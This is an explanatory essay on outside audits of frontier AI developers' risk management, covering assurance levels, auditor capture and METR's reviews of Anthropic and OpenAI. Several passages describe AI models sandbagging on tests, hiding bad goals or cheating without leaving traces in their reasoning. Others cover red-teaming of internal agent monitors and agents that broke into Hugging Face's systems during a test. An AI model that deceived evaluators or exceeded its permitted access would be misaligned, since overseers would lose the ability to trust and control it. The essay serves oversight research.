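# Third-party audits of AI companies' risk management and the capture of auditors and regulators

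## What an audit of an AI company's risk management is

A third-party audit of an AI company's risk management is an examination, by an outside body, of how the company finds, measures and reduces the severe risks of its models. The auditor sees documents and systems that the public cannot, compares them with stated criteria, and reports a conclusion on which other people can rely. Accountants do much the same with company finances, and comparable checks are common in aviation, cybersecurity and nuclear power. In AI the practice has barely begun. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, drew up a detailed plan for it and concluded that, as of December 2025, auditing in their demanding sense did not yet exist. (Several of them work for organisations that could expect to do some of the auditing, which is worth bearing in mind when they argue for more of it.)

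### Safety frameworks and internal controls

These audits concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, while each statute sets its own threshold. Unlike makers of ordinary software, frontier developers do not fully know what their models can do. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, sometimes until long after release, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The relevant abilities include helping with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

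A safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for dealing with such abilities. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). California's legislators call the document a "frontier AI framework" and require large developers to publish theirs, according to the bill digest hosted by CalMatters.

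Most frameworks have two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. First, staff test whether a new model crosses a threshold the company set in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, the company then has to add safeguards, test whether they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or release it. Early frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also committed the companies to pausing if the safeguards fell short.

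Internal controls are the procedures, approvals, records and monitoring by which a company makes sure its people follow these rules. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, a developer commits to keeping its safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. This commitment is too broad to mark as complete, so the company breaks it into controls, including a quarterly review of the threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, how, and with what result.

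Suppose the company gives that job to a named manager. Each review then produces records, such as minutes, a ticket asking engineers to adjust a filter, and an email approving the change. At the end of the year, an auditor should find records of four reviews. If those for the autumn are missing, the auditor asks the manager why and notes a deviation. If all four sets are there, the auditor enters "yes" under "implemented". That entry is useful, but less so than it seems, because all four meetings can take place on schedule and still go badly.

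### Three parties and a set of criteria

Every audit involves a company that opens its records, an auditor who examines them, and people who rely on the auditor's report, such as directors, customers, insurers, government ministries or the public. The audit is done for the people who rely on the report, because they cannot inspect the records themselves.

An audit also needs criteria that exist before the auditor starts work. In Schuett's comparison, an accounting firm checks a financial statement against a recognised standard such as IFRS. An AI auditor can use the company's own safety framework, the law, or industry best practice. The audit's assurance level, which is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, depends on the auditor's access, time and checks.

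The word "audit" has no settled meaning in AI. Homewood and colleagues call an assessment a "review" when a company submits to it voluntarily, because audits tend to be more formal. Schuett uses the term more loosely and counts METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, as an auditor, although METR does not consider itself one. So a company that announces an outside "audit" may mean a full examination of its conduct or only tests on one model.

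### One dangerous model, six kinds of check

Suppose that a month before release a developer's staff find that a new model gives novices real help towards making a biological weapon. Under the company's framework, nobody may release such a model until filters block the dangerous requests and the model's weights have stronger protection. (The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model; a thief who copied them could run it without any filters.)

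A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An outside evaluator could repeat the company's tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often reveals coding errors or results that shift with small changes in a prompt's wording. The evaluator could also examine the design of the tests, such as whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Either check could expose a company that had understated the danger, but the evaluator would not learn whether anyone acted on the results.

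In a red-team exercise, specialists attack an AI model's safeguards. If they get past the filters, the company knows it has more work to do, but a failed attack shows only that this team couldn't get past them in the time it had. An attack on the filters also wouldn't reveal a badly guarded server from which a thief could steal the model's weights.

Checking that server is more the job of a certifier, who attests that an organisation meets a published standard. Developers already hold such certificates for information security, under ISO and SOC 2 standards. A certifier might notice that too many employees can access the weights, but would have no reason to open the file on biological tests. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside evaluations and security certificates support particular technical claims,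 but they found little evidence of assurance over how the company as a whole governs its risks.

Internal auditors could fill much of that gap. They are a team inside the company that has wide access and reports to the board. They could read the minutes of the release meeting and find that a manager had approved the launch before the filters were ready, but people outside the company would probably never learn of it.

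A government inspection is an examination by officials who have legal power to demand documents and, if they find a breach, to start a process that ends in a penalty. Inspectors can enforce only what the law requires. They can act on a premature launch if the law obliges the developer to publish a framework and keep to it, but not if it obliges the developer only to publish one. The pre-release tests that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run are government evaluations rather than inspections, because developers take part voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety issues that developers then fixed before release.

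An outside auditor would trace each test result through the internal report, the decision, the safeguards and the launch, and compare each step with the framework. The auditor would catch a launch that came too early, or an alarming result that never reached the people who decided, but could still miss a model or test that the company hid. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it is the auditor's main difficulty at high assurance levels. An audit against the framework will also miss any danger that the framework leaves out.

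### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor might answer two different questions about an AI company's risk management. In a compliance audit, the auditor determines whether the company did what its framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor determines whether the framework and controls are good enough to keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose the framework requires filters that stop 90% of dangerous test requests, and the company's filters stop 93%. The company then complies with the framework. A compliance auditor need not ask whether 90% is adequate, given that an attacker can try again.

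A company can pass a compliance audit with a weak framework, because it wrote the criteria itself. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could quickly confirm. Some real policies contain wording that is almost as weak. Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and it is hard to see what conduct would breach that. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as speculative and subject to refinement. Homewood and colleagues, who collected both passages, would like companies to state instead what they will do if a given event occurs. But the more exact a promise is, the easier it is to fail an audit against it, so a company that faces only compliance audits has a reason to promise little.

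The main reason not to always assess adequacy is that the assessor needs a standard that does not come from the company, and the available standards are poor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that evaluations of dangerous abilities lacked technical standards, which made results hard to compare. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the 90% filter is adequate. A compliance audit is also more useful than the examples above suggest when the framework is public, because outsiders can judge the rules themselves and need the auditor only to check whether the company follows them, which they cannot see.

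### The layers inside the company

Most checking of a company is internal. Most listed companies have adopted the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which Schuett applies to AI. The people who build and ship the product are responsible for managing its risks. A risk function, which may include compliance and security staff, gives them expert support and monitors and challenges them. Internal audit is separate from both, independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board of directors.

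The board needs that direct line because its outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessments of how large risks are. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary case. In 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Many details were not public when Schuett wrote, and he does not claim that an internal audit team would have changed the outcome.

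Schuett found no public evidence that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. Pressure to create them has grown since. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about risk management. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, several leading American companies voluntarily agreed with the White House in September 2026 to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and a board committee to receive the reports. The agreement therefore accepts an evaluator in place of an auditor, although evaluators often test only models.

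The outside auditor, like the government authorities, stands outside this structure but mostly works through it. The auditor reads the risk function's documents, interviews operating staff, may draw on internal audit's findings, and delivers a detailed report to the board. People outside the company typically get at most a summary. Working through the company's own staff saves effort, but senior management can capture internal audit, as Schuett warns, and an outside auditor who relies on a captured internal audit team will repeat its mistakes with more authority.

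### The argument for an outsider

The case for outside audits assumes that key facts about a developer's risks are confidential, that interpreting them takes expertise, and that the company has reasons to report them favourably. If these assumptions hold, public documents and the company's own account are not enough, and a qualified outsider has to examine the confidential information directly.

Some confidentiality is necessary. A developer may use a dangerous model only internally, where no outsider can test it, and a full description of its safeguards would help people break them. The main objection is that much of the secrecy is a choice, and that a law could make companies publish more, which would be cheaper than an audit and would not require anyone to trust an auditor. Brundage and colleagues agree that companies should disclose more. Some secrecy would remain, though, because no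 sensible disclosure law would make a company publish directions for getting round its bioweapon filters. Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Auditors were presumably behind only a few of them, but a developer's weights are an unusually attractive target for theft.

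Auditors need technical expertise, since a log of biological tests means nothing to most readers, but much of that expertise is inside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point and has an interest in making it, but an independent comparison of possible reviewers also found gaps. Homewood and colleagues rated the large accounting firms high on compliance work and low on AI, and found that firms which evaluate models had no experience of compliance reviews. They suggest combining the two. Governments could do the audits themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most agencies can hire and keep enough specialists. They would have private auditors do the examining while public authorities set the standards and punish negligence. Until good mixed teams exist, an outside opinion will sometimes be less well informed than the company's own.

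An AI company has reasons to report favourably on its own models, since delaying a major model is extremely expensive and the people who run the tests are often the people who built it. Schuett expects them to play down bad results, consciously or not. A disaster would be expensive too, through lawsuits and lost customers. That is a reasonable argument for trusting the company about faults that customers would soon notice, but a weak one for a rare catastrophe whose victims are mostly strangers to the company. A more serious objection to outside audits is that auditors have incentives of their own. When the company chooses and pays them, they want to keep the client, so the audit may replace one biased source with another that merely looks impartial. A valuable reputation gives auditors some reason to resist this pressure, but the argument for outside audits holds only to the extent that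 the auditors are actually independent.

A developer can capture its auditor because the auditor depends on it for fees, access and repeat business, and the people who rely on the report see too little to notice a lenient conclusion. An industry can also capture its regulator, because officials need the developers' information and expertise to supervise them, and each decision matters far more to the companies than to any one member of the public who might object.

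## What auditors check and how much confidence their findings give

Whether readers can notice a lenient audit depends on what the auditor did and how much of it the report discloses. The auditor chooses which claims to check, agrees on a scope, obtains access, gathers evidence, reports the findings and follows up. Problems at any of these steps can make an audit weaker than it looks.

### Claims and criteria

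Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check claims about deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judge that company policies fully cover only information security and partly cover the rest, so an audit against those policies alone would leave gaps.

The auditor then needs a way to grade the claim. The cheapest method that Homewood and colleagues consider is to grade the safety framework's wording as it stands, which leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can instead break each commitment into controls, such as a quarterly review, or the auditor can grade how mature a process is on a scale from one to five. If a company promises to forecast when models will reach dangerous abilities, level one means it makes few forecasts or none. At level three,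 often the target, forecasts follow a written process and managers use them in decisions. Homewood and colleagues think maturity grades go further than a compliance audit needs, since the auditor only has to know where compliance begins.

Few existing outside standards would suit an adequacy assessment of frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards address narrow systems, built for one kind of task. Such standards typically start from the system's intended use. That works for software that reads X-rays, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, including many dangerous ones its developer never intended. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

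Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem: those on which scientists disagree, those where emerging AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree what to do but have not done it. An auditor can report a clear failure only in the third case. Where the science is unsettled, the finding is a matter of judgement.

Work on common methods is under way. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing resources cover an AI system from start to finish or come with evidence that they work in practice, so they built a prototype framework to fill the gap. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has refocused on the science of evaluation and considers third-party evaluators crucial to trust in AI.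 It mainly studies how to measure what AI systems can do, which helps auditors check a company's tests more than its risk management.

Evaluators also have a first standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends as a basis for contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that under AEF-1, payment may not depend on the results, evaluators choose their own methods, and they disclose who they are, what they examined, any limits on access or publication, and their conflicts of interest. These rules make an evaluation easier to trust, but they do not define how much risk is acceptable.

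### Scope

The contract specifies which models, systems, offices and period the auditor will examine. If this scope is too narrow, the auditor can draw a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about the part it examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

An auditor might examine the public chatbot while a research model inside the company runs under looser controls. Or the auditor might test a version with different filters from the one customers use, which matters because a new tool or a relaxed setting can change what a system will do. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but help with it once other software breaks the job into steps and gives the model tools. Strong defenses on the public service also don't protect the model's weights if the servers that store them are exposed.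 Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have had AI research stolen.

One proposed remedy is to examine the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and its use of that hardware, and how it makes decisions. This is expensive, and a company can reasonably object to an unlimited search. A workable compromise is to define the scope, let the auditor widen it if something turns up, and list every exclusion in the report with the reason for it. The auditor can also write down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, which makes it harder for either side to change them later.

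### Access, and how companies protect their secrets

Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send it prompts and read its answers, as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data. The version of the model also matters, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them. To test for that knowledge, the auditor needs a version with minimal safeguards, which the public never gets.

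Much of the evidence about a company comes from outside the model. Homewood and colleagues sort it by how close it comes to actual practice. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company means to govern itself. Internal reports, approval emails and request tickets show that a process exists and who used it. Interviews, and walkthroughs in which the auditor follows a task from start to finish, can reveal undocumented habits. Test results, system logs and the auditor's own experiments allow direct checks of technical claims. Training records and computing logs can also point to a model that the company never mentioned.

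Interviews are valuable because employees sometimes tell an outsider what they have not told senior management. They may also hold back because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or want to protect a launch that they expect to profit from. If employees know that an auditor will read their messages, they may move awkward discussions to channels that leave no record. Private interviews and whistleblower protections help, but an auditor can't assume that employees who report no problems know of none.

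Homewood and colleagues illustrate the security risk to the company with the case of an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. The usual precautions are to have auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, record which files they open, and give different auditors different parts of the sensitive material so that nobody holds all of it.

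Newer methods are meant to let auditors check secrets without seeing them. A secure enclave is a sealed-off area of a computer where an auditor can run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. This protects the company's secrets and also hides the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves using software called PySyft, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim about data is true without revealing the data, are still too slow for frontier models.

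Sometimes a company will refuse to provide evidence, as far as its contract and the law allow. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may, unless the company can justify the refusal. Without that rule, a company could improve its result by withholding the worst evidence.

### Evidence, deviations and corrections

Auditors usually test a random selection of controls, repeat some of the company's own model tests, and compare sources that should agree, such as an email approving a safeguard and a log of when engineers switched it on.

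When the sources disagree, the auditor has to decide whether the deviation is material, meaning it would change the conclusion a reader draws from the report. A bioweapon filter that was off for a weekend would probably be material, while missing minutes from one routine meeting probably would not be if other records show that the meeting's decisions took effect. Financial auditors have thresholds to guide them, but Brundage and colleagues found no agreement on questions such as how large a change in a model's abilities should cancel an earlier finding. Materiality is therefore largely left to the auditor's judgement, which is where a lenient auditor has the most freedom. As one check, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several auditors the same evidence and measuring how often they reach the same conclusion.

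The company then sees a draft. It needs the chance to correct factual errors, because an outsider can easily misread an unfamiliar log, and a mistaken finding of noncompliance can unfairly damage the company. But correcting facts can turn into bargaining over the conclusion. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company comment only at fixed points, keeping its comments and the auditor's answers on file, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

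### The report and the follow-up

A full report includes the audit's scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions with any reservations, reasoning and recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. If outsiders get only a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to attest that the summary is fair.

A company that volunteers for an audit can disclose much less than this. It could publish nothing, or only the fact that an audit took place, as some nuclear plants do after a confidential review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Staff may be more candid when a review is confidential, but outsiders get little reason for confidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites its Canadian counterpart's view that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold data on biological weapons and techniques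 that succeed in defeating safeguards.

After an audit, the company has to decide whether to delay a release or training run until it has fixed the problems found. Homewood and colleagues' least demanding option involves no delay, and even their most comprehensive package delays certain actions only until the company complies in key areas. A delay gives the company a reason to fix problems but also to rush, so the auditor should test the fixes. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the report is published. This is good for safety, but unless the report mentions the fixes, readers cannot tell whether the company was already careful or acted only because of the audit.

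### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how far to trust an audit. The costs are rough guesses, and the dates are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly black-box access to versions of one system, plus written reasoning, some documents and key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Yes |
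| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, safety cases, decision and computing records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | By early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
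| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment. In some other professions, work at this level would not count as an audit.

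An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor can catch sloppiness and selective reporting by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that customers get the same model the auditor examined. But they still have to assume that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

AAL-3 covers every model and decision, and the auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen. This should reveal most concealment. But the auditor has to trust the monitoring equipment, and a company that tampered with it, or colluded with others, might still deceive the auditor.

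AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can. Its methods resemble those used to verify arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Hardware produces signed records of what it has run, and separate teams attack the monitoring system to see if they can fool it. Such an audit could rule out significant deception, except by techniques nobody has thought of yet.

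Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. It matches the best existing practice, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is one of the few examples they give. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal because it relies less on trusting the company's statements and covers more of the company. This group might include, for example, any developer that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They do not recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 yet because neither is feasible, but they want trials to begin.

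The recommendation is sensible given the costs, but neither of the recommended levels can rule out deception. For now, a clean result is therefore worth most to people who already believe the company is honest. The levels are also preliminary sketches, according to their own description, so two audits with the same label could differ a good deal in quality until someone defines the levels more tightly.

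### A worked example: models used inside the company

Suppose a developer claims that, over the past year, its staff never used a model above its risk threshold without the required safeguards. An outside check would be useful, since Gomez and colleagues found that current external assurance largely leaves out the risks of using models internally before release. The claim is true only if the company knows which models are above the threshold and where staff used them, and if the safeguards were on the whole time.

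With access only to documents, the auditor could read the policy, see who was responsible for it, find a record of the board discussing internal use, and obtain a signed statement from management that nobody broke the rule. This would establish that the company has a rule and that its executives are willing to sign a statement that it was followed, but not that engineers followed it in their daily work.

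Now suppose the company lists 40 internal uses of high-risk models, and the auditor picks ten at random. For each one, the auditor compares the approval with the record of when the safeguards came on, and interviews the engineers. This is much better evidence, but a small sample can miss a rare breach. If two of the 40 uses broke the rule, a random sample of ten would miss both about 56% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 24%. Checking all 40 would remove this risk, but the company could still have left a 41st use off the list. An engineer might mention that use in an interview, but the auditor can't count on it.

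Independent logs can help an auditor detect activities that a company left out of its records. In compute accounting, the data centre's hardware or an outside cloud provider records how much computing the company used, and the auditor compares the total with the declared training runs and internal uses. If the declared activities explain 98% of the total, anything hidden has to fit into the remaining 2%. That could rule out a secret training run above a certain size. But running a finished model for a small team takes far less computing than training it did, so an undeclared use might still fit. Switching off a filter takes almost no computing, so the auditor would also want tamper-evident records of the safeguards' settings. Even those records would not cover a copy of the model's weights that someone carried out of the building on a USB stick, an example Brundage and colleagues use to show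 how small an action can defeat an audit. They suggest rewarding employees who report hidden computing or theft.

An auditor's conclusion should claim only what the evidence supports. After reading documents, the auditor can say that a rule exists and that management claims to have followed it. After sampling, the auditor can report no breach in the cases examined. With good logs, the auditor might be able to say that there was no undisclosed run above a stated size and that the safeguards stayed on for every logged use. All of these conclusions also depend on the tests that placed models above or below the threshold. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, the company could leave the model unprotected and still comply with its rule.

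### Findings that expire

A correct finding can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a year between audits would span about three releases. They expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about governance last longest, since companies seldom change who may overrule a safety decision.

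Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model version and safeguard settings. If these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until the auditor had looked again. Certified organisations in information security and aviation already work under similar rules. For AI, much of the monitoring technology still needs development, and there is no agreed definition of a material change, which is a problem here too.

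Staff may follow the rules more carefully when they know an auditor is coming, so an annual audit can give too favourable a picture of the year it covers. Homewood and colleagues point out that this effect is useful when audits are tied to releases, because staff are then more careful when the risk is high. However, companies are likely to resist delays to their releases, and problems could go unnoticed in a long gap between releases.

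### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike a company's financial accounts, an AI model may behave differently while it is being audited. It may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also do well only because its training included the test questions. Auditors may also fail to draw out an ability that a determined attacker would find. So a test in which a model succeeds at a dangerous task is usually stronger evidence than one in which it fails.

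Auditors have some defences, though none offers a guarantee. They can keep their tests private and plant marked data in them to detect later whether a developer trained on the material. They can also make tests resemble real use and spend more effort on getting the model to perform. At AAL-2 and above, they can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. That minimum has now passed, so auditors should not assume that AI systems still lack this ability.

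Sandbagging would also undermine the claim about internal use. A model that hid its abilities would appear to fall below the company's threshold, and the auditor would have no reason to look for safeguards that the rules did not require.

### Do audits create false confidence?

Because of these limits, an audit might do more harm than no audit. Homewood and colleagues warn that an audit that wrongly passes a company gives its staff and outsiders a false sense of security. Customers might then use a system for riskier work, and officials might watch the company less closely. Accountants have long faced a related problem called the expectations gap, in which the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

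The replies answer part of this. Validity conditions and continuous monitoring stop people from relying on an old finding after the facts have changed, but they don't help when a finding was wrong from the start. Disclosed limits help with the second problem if readers see and understand them. A customer who learns from a press release that a model is "independently audited" probably won't look for the paragraph on excluded systems. The assurance levels are meant to make that information short enough to include in the press release, though people who don't know how little "AAL-1" covers may mistake it for a pass mark.

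Audits can also improve safety even if nobody outside the company believes the report. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and a company that fixes a fault before release is safer whether or not the public hears about it. Without an audit, many people will go on trusting the company's own statements, which have the same blind spots as an audit and more bias.

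The objection is therefore strongest against an audit that publishes only a verdict. It is much weaker when the audit also publishes its scope, assurance level and validity conditions, but it still has some force because an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit cannot rule out deception. Officials who cut back their own checks because of such an audit would be relying on the company's honesty.

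## What outside reviewers of AI companies have done so far

Most of the detailed public reviews of frontier developers by outsiders come from METR, the research nonprofit that Schuett counted as an auditor. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and credit for using them. It has tested some models, including DeepSeek's, without involving their makers. Reviewing how a company manages risk, however, requires the company to share its files, and so far companies have decided for themselves whether to do so.

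### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a flaw in code or corrupting its successors' training data. The models were already in use, and Anthropic presented the exercise as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose. An internal team reviewed the argument, and Anthropic asked METR to review it too.

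METR began its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on August 20 and published the review on October 28. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff saw the unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy. Because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read METR's text before publication, but did not change it.

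METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its judgement would rest on and asked the company to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake in the first answer favoured the company, though it may well have been an honest one.

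METR made less progress on other checks. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates mattered to its view of what the model could do.

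METR ultimately agreed that the risk was very low. It still had three significant and nine minor objections to the report, down from six significant and seventeen minor ones to an earlier draft, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of them. METR's main remaining worry was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, leaving no trace in its written reasoning.

The next review was quicker and more critical. Anthropic sent METR a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report, and METR published separate reviews of the old and new versions in March. METR (2026) also promised another review if the final public text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can compare the two published reviews to see what Anthropic fixed after METR objected. Two significant and six minor objections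 in the first review no longer appear in the second.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR was unsure, though, about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. The review also criticised the evidence on what the model could do, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. None of them thought that three months of better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher. But Anthropic's documentation for the model showed that three had at first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers when the company followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and asked for tests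 that could rule out dangerous abilities more rigorously.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer can get it only after the model is released, when it is too late to advise against the release.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review altogether but didn't, and METR reworded one minor point to protect information about training. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way. METR describes the veto as a feature of a pilot and wants companies to have only the right to redact in future. Private messages from Anthropic also resolved a few objections, and readers have to take METR's word that the explanations were good.

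METR has since reviewed Anthropic's reports a section at a time. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its opinion of the section on automated research and development, again in two versions. It published reviews of two sections of the company's August report in October and November. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Specialists probably assess single chapters better than a generalist would, but this arrangement leaves no outsider responsible for judging how the chapters fit together or what the whole report omits.

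### Reviews of methods and monitoring

METR's work with OpenAI has mostly been narrower. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on the experiments OpenAI had used to test its open-weight gpt-oss models, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it, so OpenAI could not undo a release based on mistaken results. METR's advice concerned whether OpenAI could trust the results, not how it then decides what to release.

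METR warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its August 2025 post about GPT-5, a condition it said applied to no other report on its website. The warning at least let readers give the post less weight.

Two exercises tested safeguards directly. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). Later in the year a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both teams found new vulnerabilities. Such tests give better evidence about a safeguard than most document reviews can. How much the monitoring covers also matters, and in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring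 of Claude Code, a programming agent, from 10% to nearly 100%.

The broadest review so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might deliberately cause harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between February 16 and March 16, 2026. They let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see confidential evidence about how staff controlled the agents. METR gave each company a private report and let it decide which confidential evidence could appear in the public one, but the companies had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. These terms were better than those OpenAI had set for GPT-5 or Anthropic for Opus 4.6. Having four rivals in one study may have helped, because a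 company that insisted on a veto would have looked bad beside the others.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood examine how the agents had behaved.

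According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did this work over six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI had planned on two days. OpenAI invited the team back once to clarify how it had compiled the data, and again to provide a fuller set of transcripts after the team had noted gaps in a draft (METR, 2026). The team eventually received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

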